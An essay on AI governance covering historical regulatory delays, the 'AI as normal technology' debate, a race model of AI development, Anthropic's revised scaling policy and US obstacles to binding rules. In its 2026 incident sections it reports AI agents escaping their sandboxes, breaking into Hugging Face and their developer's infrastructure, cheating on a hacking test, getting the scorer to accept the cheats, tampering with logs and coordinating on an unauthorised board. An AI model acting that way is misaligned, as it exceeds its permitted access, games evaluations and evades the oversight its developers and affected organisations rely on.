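Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove wrong. LawAI recommends something similar for AI under the name "optionality". Because nobody knows what transformative systems will be able to do, it wants governments to prepare for a broad range of scenarios instead of planning for only one. This is sensible, but it assumes that governments can use their options in time.

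### Factory law, 1802 to 1867

Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. Parliament passed the first factory law, the Health and Morals of Apprentices Act, 31 years later, in 1802. It limited apprentices, many of them pauper children, to 12 hours of work a day and required mills to ventilate their rooms and provide some schooling. Local magistrates had to appoint two unpaid visitors, a magistrate and a clergyman, for the mills in their area, but few of them inspected the mills, and owners mostly ignored the law. Meanwhile, steam power let owners build in towns, where they hired children from local families instead of taking apprentices, so the act covered a shrinking share of the children working in mills.

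An act of 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills, but again left enforcement to magistrates. Parliament did not create a professional inspectorate until 1833, and it at first consisted of four men with the right to enter textile mills. England had no civil register of births until 1837, so nobody could easily prove how old a child was, and the inspectors depended on certificates from surgeons. Their reports helped bring about the act of 1844, which made owners fence dangerous machinery. Parliament extended the system to most other industries in 1867.

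It therefore took 62 years to get from the first modern mill to the first professional inspector, and nearly a century to reach general coverage. The delay came mainly from the owners' resistance and the need to build a body that could check whether they obeyed. Ignorance explains little of it, since doctors in Manchester had reported on fevers in the mills in the 1780s and 1790s. Two generations of children suffered in the meantime, but Parliament could still correct its mistakes. A delay that long would be far more dangerous with a technology whose worst harms can't be undone.

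### Nuclear control, 1946 to 1970

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their weapons first, and it would not give up its veto. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

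The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, began work in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, 24 years after Baruch's speech. Five states had the bomb by then. Inspections remained weak for another generation because the agency mainly checked material governments declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and in 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gave inspectors wider access.

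The Collingridge dilemma hardly applied to nuclear weapons, because everyone knew what the bomb did before the diplomats first met. Rivalry caused the delay, and the eventual system depended on bombs needing enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and track. If technology moved ten times faster, the same 24 years of diplomacy would span 240 years of change at the old rate.

Institutions can respond quickly to a new technology. Scientists first combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to discuss the dangers, and had federal safety guidelines by 1976. But they were a small community, and most of them depended on public grants, so the government could enforce its rules by withholding money. It can't do that to AI companies that raise their own.

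### The case that AI is normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that AI needs exceptional treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, so they expect its effects to be very large. They also expect those effects to take decades, because change happens in stages that can each move only so fast: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and organisations and laws adjust.

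Safety is one of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. To show why caution is reasonable, they describe a sepsis detection tool sold by the hospital records company Epic. It did well in Epic's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis.

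Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adapt slowly to new technology, and electricity is one of their examples. Its effect on productivity was delayed for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI tools, but this use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

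They take a similar line on control, arguing that the danger comes from a machine's power, meaning its ability to change the world, and that people decide how much power to give it. A company will not let a system make important decisions until it has performed well on minor ones, and a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips would soon be switched off. Engineers already have many ways to limit the damage, including audits, automatic shut-offs and giving a program access only to what its task requires.

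They also don't think competition makes AI special. American meatpackers, mines, steamboat operators and garment factories all neglected safety when others bore the consequences, until regulation stopped them. The harm from careless use of AI falls mostly on the country that allows it. They therefore consider nuclear power a better comparison than nuclear weapons, since there was no arms race in unsafe reactors. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which removes the part of the problem most like the events of 1946.

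They mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and limit the harm. They prefer it to nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on releasing model weights. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences in email filters, browsers and staff training. They also support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and, with some caution, open models and competition between regulators. They argue that nonproliferation would leave everyone relying on a few companies' models and a single line of defence. Resilience also partly answers Collingridge, because a government can strengthen its hospitals' defences without knowing which attack will come.

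Some of these measures would backfire if the authors are wrong. They admit that open models and competition could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

### Replies, and what the authors have said since

Thompson agrees that AI is changing the labour market slowly, but not that its risks are normal. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) answers him by separating two arguments that readers had often merged. Slow diffusion explains why jobs change gradually, but it does not protect anyone from attackers, who don't need to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. The case against alarm about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

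Their best evidence is that software tools anyone can download have been finding security flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained the advantage because they used the same tools on their own systems. They concede that this took time, and that in the early internet years 15-year-olds brought down leading e-commerce sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk now. They still oppose nonproliferation, since AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the leading models within months. If restrictions delay rivals by only months, they say, governments should use that time to build resilience.

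They acknowledge that the US government has done little of this. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they describe a federal state hampered by veto points and procedure. This weakens the claim that familiar tools are enough, because tools help only if someone uses them, and the local magistrates who were supposed to enforce the 1802 act mostly did not.

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the essay neglects recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that a better-designed system still can't remove the obstacles outside it, such as regulation, slow organisations and the need to experiment on the real world. In a footnote they acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and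 that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about all of it. Governments therefore have good reason not to rely entirely on the thesis, however plausible it is.

### What the evidence of 2026 shows

The best-known measure of AI's abilities comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though in March it corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. By May, models were reaching the limit of the measure, as METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above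 16 hours were unreliable. The measure is good evidence of rapid progress but weak evidence about what an organisation can safely delegate, because a hospital, for example, could not rely on a model that fails half the time.

Evidence on research automation comes mostly from the AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Narayanan pointed out in a note that month that the share at the level above this, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, was still zero. He added that software teams whose AI now writes nearly all their code ship products somewhat faster, but that the benefit to users remains unclear.

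The economist Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026) summarises the dispute over whether this work is already speeding up AI progress. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration there. Smith cautions that METR's report uses an internal capability index and unpublished data, so outsiders cannot verify much of it. The technologist Ramez Naam sees no sign of acceleration yet, and argues that OpenAI's figures show AI automating only short stretches of research, with each further gain taking more resources than the last. The two sides use different data, and independent access to company records would do more to settle the dispute than further argument.

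Adoption has moved much more slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census question, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use it in a little under five years. Reorganising the work would take longer, because a firm can count as a user when a few employees consult a chatbot. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts with a bank whose chatbot still can't sort out a funds transfer.

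Forecasts cover almost the whole range between the two views. In a June 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the date for the first general AI system moved from mid-2030 in February 2025, as recorded by MacAskill and Moorhouse, to October 2032 in July 2026, despite rapid progress in between. At the fast end, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

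Some of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that beats a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation, while the Metaculus question relies on a set of tests. People inside the companies know more than outsiders, but they also have money and reputations at stake. A government can't reasonably plan on any single date from this range.

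### Two speeds, two sets of problems

The evidence fits a world in which abilities grow fast and most organisations change slowly. Whether that is reassuring depends on the problem.

| Problem | Which speed matters most | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses and changes in work | Adoption | Employers have to reorganise before they can replace people |
| Errors and bias in hospitals, courts and banks | Adoption | The harm begins when an institution relies on the system |
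| Cyberattacks and help with weapons | Capability | An attacker needs only access to a model |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Capability | It could happen before any customer has used the model |
| Military rivalry | Capability, and beliefs about it | A state may react to what it expects a rival to have |
| Concentration of power | Both | A developer or a government could gain an advantage early and extend it as others come to depend on AI |

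Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for the first two rows. Sector regulators already exist and can learn as the technology spreads, and they start with far more than Parliament had in 1802. Attacks, loss of control and military rivalry are closer to the nuclear case, with less time available and nothing as easy to track as uranium. For these risks, AI looks harder to govern than earlier technologies, and slow adoption by banks and hospitals offers little protection.

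The two camps have also moved closer on one important point. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2025 argued that regulators were right to focus on how people use AI and, with few exceptions, not on how companies develop it. In his September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human checks, could upset the balance that keeps people in control. He called it arguably a more important and more tractable target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power. To enforce a rule on closed loops, officials would have to see a developer's research while it was under way, much as the inspectors of 1833 could enter a working mill.

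## Why do AI companies keep racing when they warn of the danger?

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI could be catastrophic. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace its progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Both companies went on building more capable models. The two men may not mean their warnings, or they may mean them but think that stopping alone would be worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how people who sincerely fear a catastrophe could end up racing anyway.

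### A race between two teams

In their model, each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that sincerely believes its rivals would use powerful AI badly has a high e, even if it doesn't hate them.

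Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. The laggard's system would then work with a probability of about s − d, which is also its expected payoff. If it holds back and lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − d > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.

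The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

| Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Why the laggard doesn't overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% | It would have to drop every precaution, and a certain disaster is no better than losing |
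| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | Winning with safety of 0.2 is worth 0.2, the same as letting the leader win |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | None | Winning with safety of 0.5 is worth 0.5, the same as letting the leader win |

Neither team in the first row wants a disaster, and both know the odds exactly. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.3. At full enmity the leader would count that win as worth nothing, so it accepts an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

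The outcome is worst when two teams are equally capable (d = 0). The leader's safety is then 0 however mild the enmity, so disaster is certain. That is hard to believe, and it follows from the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2 and e at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

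| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to the race usually increases the risk. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

Surprisingly, secrecy seems safer than transparency in a race, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach agreements.

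Later work weakens the case for secrecy. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model rival states in a race where a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. They call the strength of this link decisiveness, and their model gives the d/e result as decisiveness grows without limit. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness exceeds about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 in the final score wins about 77 per cent of the time. In less decisive races public knowledge is safer, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less.

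Narayanan and Kapoor believe rivals can match the leading models within months. If so, a small lead in AI currently gives little advantage, and openness about capabilities should help ease the race. That could change if AI takes over AI research, since a small lead might then grow quickly.

Models of AI races give different results for teams that are far behind. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wide gap is safe because the laggard gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of rival states, finds similar restraint when the rivalry is moderate or the laggard is weak. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that trailing makes participants in a simplified game less careful, which is weak evidence about how a company's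 board would behave.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a race with one finish line and one prize, whereas AI companies sell products every day and need the income to pay for the next AI system. It includes no payoff for the public, which would bear most of the harm. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds of disaster, but real executives disagree, and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated will cut precautions without feeling reckless. Finally, it treats disaster as all or nothing, so no team can learn from a near miss.

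Safety doesn't always slow a company down. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in a GovAI brief, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, that a reputation for care can attract customers, partners and staff. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's carelessness could cause one too, both sides took fewer precautions, because each bore the full burden of its own care while the other's conduct still put it at risk.

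### Anthropic's change of policy

In 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which many readers took as a promise to pause even if its rivals did not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic now argues that the overall risk depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

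The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep, on its own, at least its existing protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. It now only recommends security strong enough to stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model.

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay, until its own safeguards catch up, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. A close race with one careless rival, the most dangerous case in the model of the race, meets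 neither condition. Anthropic also judges for itself whether either condition is met.

Anthropic says that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but a rough calculation with the 2013 model, not included in the original paper, points the other way in one case. Suppose a leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the leader binds itself to complete safety. The laggard then has little need to cut corners, because it can win with safety just under 0.8. The risk of disaster falls from 60 per cent to about 20, although the leader loses the race.

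With several rivals the benefit can disappear, because the others still race one another, and two evenly matched ones would abandon their precautions as before. Anthropic has several strong rivals, and the model leaves out the safety research that Anthropic says it would lose. So Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it depends on how closely its competitors are matched with each other, which the policy doesn't discuss.

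Karnofsky, who had defined transformative AI ten years earlier, led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if others did not match them. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the commitments were firmer. A critic replying on another forum argued that the old text was worded as unconditional and that the change was therefore massive.

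*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, gives some support to each side. The old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, but Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund also note that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or even a pause. The new policy requires regular reports on overall risk, including the risk from some models that Anthropic uses only internally. The two went from a negative view of the change to a fairly positive one, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

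They also say the change gave up the influence of a real pause, which would have shown that a leading company took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending a release will not have that effect. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026), but rivals can't rely on that as they could on a promise.

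### Measuring risk against rivals

Other companies besides Anthropic also made their safeguards depend on their competitors. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them measure risk against competitors' models, explicitly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's version is the most detailed. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only after it has rigorously confirmed the facts and judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the rival.

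The reasoning has some force, because guarding one company's model achieves less if a terrorist can already use another company's unguarded model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar case for the companies. Its guidance warns that fixed standards, though clear and consistent, could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

Williams and colleagues raise several objections. A company would have to know how capable a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it, yet in 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed one of the company's thresholds. Attackers may not know which model is the least protected, or may do better by combining two models. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving someone dangerous health advice, increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. The chance of losing control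 of a system also accumulates across companies. If six companies each accepted an independent 1 per cent chance because the others did, the chance of at least one failure would be about 6 per cent.

Clauses that let an AI company relax its safety rules when a competitor is less careful appear to have few precedents in other industries. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more people. Under such clauses, the least responsible company sets the standard. Safety standards might fall suddenly, after one company defects, or through small steps that each look harmless.

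### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was internally testing several models' hacking abilities, with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

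OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on their visit. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, summarises the findings. The agents found a universal way to cheat on the hacking test within four hours, then spent days working out how to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each supposed to be confined to its own sandbox, used an unauthorised message board. METR reported that about 700 of them joined the attack, whose main aim seemed to be learning how the scoring worked.

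OpenAI had time to prevent the Hugging Face intrusion. According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI called the result a failure of alignment as much as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report (2026) concludes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. So OpenAI had suitable safeguards but had not applied them to its research. One would expect this of a company in a hurry, but companies that aren't racing also ignore warnings.

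The harm came from a system that no customer had used, and OpenAI did not need to win the race to cause it. This fits the original model less well than the version in which every competitor's carelessness matters.

Anthropic had similar failures. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased Anthropic model had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

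### What the pauses show

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the measures they took over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to OpenAI's flagship model.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
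| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations, and training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the training, as disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September |
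| OpenAI | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests | Shelved, as reported on 28 September |

The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, but found no easy way to do so while hiding their activity from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access during frontier training and resumed training on 1 October.

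The public learned this on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood had described weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

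These pauses count against the simplest version of the model. In that model, a company in a close race gives up safety, but OpenAI gave up time and a release without any promise from its rivals. Near misses probably changed its estimate of the danger. OpenAI was also partly protecting itself, since the agents had attacked its infrastructure and exposed it to lawsuits and investigations. Containing agents protects a developer as well as the public, so a self-interested company will pay for a good deal of it. It has much less reason to pay for precautions against harm that falls mainly on other people, such as an attack with a biological weapon that its AI helped make.

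Otherwise, the pauses fit the model. They were short, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Most cost little revenue, because OpenAI stopped training and internal use but kept selling its existing models. The GPT-6.1 Astra pause probably cost more.

AI companies are under strong commercial pressure to keep going. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, compared with a reported figure of more than $40 billion in mid-August. In the same week Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors at that price are paying for years of growth, so a year-long pause would be far harder for a company to defend than an 11-day one. We can't tell from the events of 2026 whether any company would attempt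 a year-long pause.

### Employees

The model treats each team as a single decision-maker, but companies depend on researchers who are hard to replace and who can see risks that outsiders can't. Anthropic's policy gives them some means to act. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates on those reports, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate or use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Most staff can also read the company's risk reports without redactions.

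These channels help enforce only what the policy promises. Since Anthropic no longer says it will pause when risks are unacceptable, an employee who thinks it should pause has no breach to report. Staff can also resign, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Few people will give up their equity, and those who stay have a stake in the company's growth through their shares. Many may also believe their employer is more careful than its rivals, which would give them the same reason to keep going as their managers have.

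### Could the companies stop together?

In the model, both teams would gain from an agreement. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if both teams were completely safe, the leader would still win, and its payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the laggard's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. But the laggard could get almost 0.8 by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) is more hopeful about motives. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. Conditional promises like Anthropic's could work among such firms if each could see what the others were doing. When they can't see well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each firm carries on hoping another will quit first. Which model is closer to the truth matters because an agreement needs penalties if the laggard would cheat even against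 a safe leader, but good monitoring may be enough if the laggard only fears stopping while others continue.

US antitrust law also makes it harder for AI companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back new models looks much like a cartel restricting supply. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation, such as joint testing and shared information. Felstead looks for ways to allow this cooperation without abandoning the core principles of competition policy.

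Companies do cooperate to some extent despite antitrust concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have evaluated each other's models. Distrust is probably a bigger obstacle than antitrust law. The US Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a joint plan, but that wouldn't show OpenAI whether a rival had really stopped training. A law that bound every developer would avoid the antitrust question, because the companies would not have to make an agreement with each other. It could also give inspectors access that competitors won't grant each other.

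## Why do governments struggle to set binding rules?

A law covering every frontier developer would free each one from having to trust its rivals, and at least one developer wants such a law. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the US government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. By December Congress had still passed no general law on frontier AI. Instead, the federal government had an executive order that relied on voluntary participation and a page of commitments signed by six companies. An earlier government letter had also taken one company's best models offline for almost three weeks.

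Four obstacles recur in the United States. New administrations undo their predecessors' rules, the companies that a rule would burden are better organised than the public that would benefit, no agency is responsible for the whole problem, and officials know less about the models than the people who build them do.

### Rules that change with the president

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Biden had also collected voluntary safety commitments from companies. For *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, published after Trump's election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

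In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a third Biden measure, which would have capped exports of AI chips to many countries and created an export category for model weights. The new administration said the measure stifled innovation.

Little of this dispute was about dangerous models. Biden's order combined safety tests with measures on discrimination and workers' rights, and Trump's replacement called for AI free from "ideological bias". Safety testing thus became part of one party's programme, and the other party revoked it along with the rest.

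### The fight over state laws

Without federal rules, states began to write their own, and AI companies complained that they would have to obey fifty different sets of rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to $500 million of broadband funding, so that states that kept enforcing their laws would lose their share. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a milder five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

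The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. He would therefore have expected AI companies to influence regulation more effectively than the public. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million a year each and would be worth $10 a year to each of 260 million adults. The public would gain $2.6 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion, but every company would hire lobbyists and hardly any of the adults would call a senator.

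The ban on state AI laws failed because it also threatened people who were already organised. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who stood to lose powers, signed letters against it. The vote is therefore better evidence that state officials defend their powers than that senators wanted strict rules for AI. It also shows how far Congress favours the status quo. This tendency preserved the state laws in 2025, but in most years it protects AI companies from a federal law.

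The companies have since spent much more on politics. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Meta, which lobbies on many subjects, spent about $26 million in 2025. Campaign money is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised donations, including some from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour safeguards.

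It is hard to show that this money changed any particular vote. But it can have an effect without defeating many candidates, because legislators considering sponsoring a similar bill can see what happened to the last sponsor. Both sides' money comes from AI companies, so even the case for regulation depends partly on what one developer is willing to fund.

After the Senate vote, Congress also left a ban on state AI laws out of the annual defence bill, but the administration kept trying to block them. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband funds. A president can't cancel a state's laws by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. The White House (2026) then asked Congress for a national framework to replace conflicting state laws, but the framework was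 still a proposal in July. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, treats the executive order of June 2026 as the next step in the same policy.

### An order addressed to half the government

Trump signed that order on 2 June (full text in Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Much of it directs agencies to improve their defences against hackers. The part on frontier models puts three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency). They must consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's assistant for science and technology, and the Secretary of Commerce (through the National Institute of Standards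 and Technology).

Together they were to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order forbids using this scheme to create a compulsory licence or approval.

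The number of days was negotiated, even though the scheme was voluntary. An unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The companies got most of what they wanted.

The threshold covers only hacking. A model that was poor at hacking would not qualify even if it was very good at helping someone make a pathogen, or if its developer could not reliably control it. One would expect this when agencies built for cyber defence divide up a general problem, because each takes the part it already knows.

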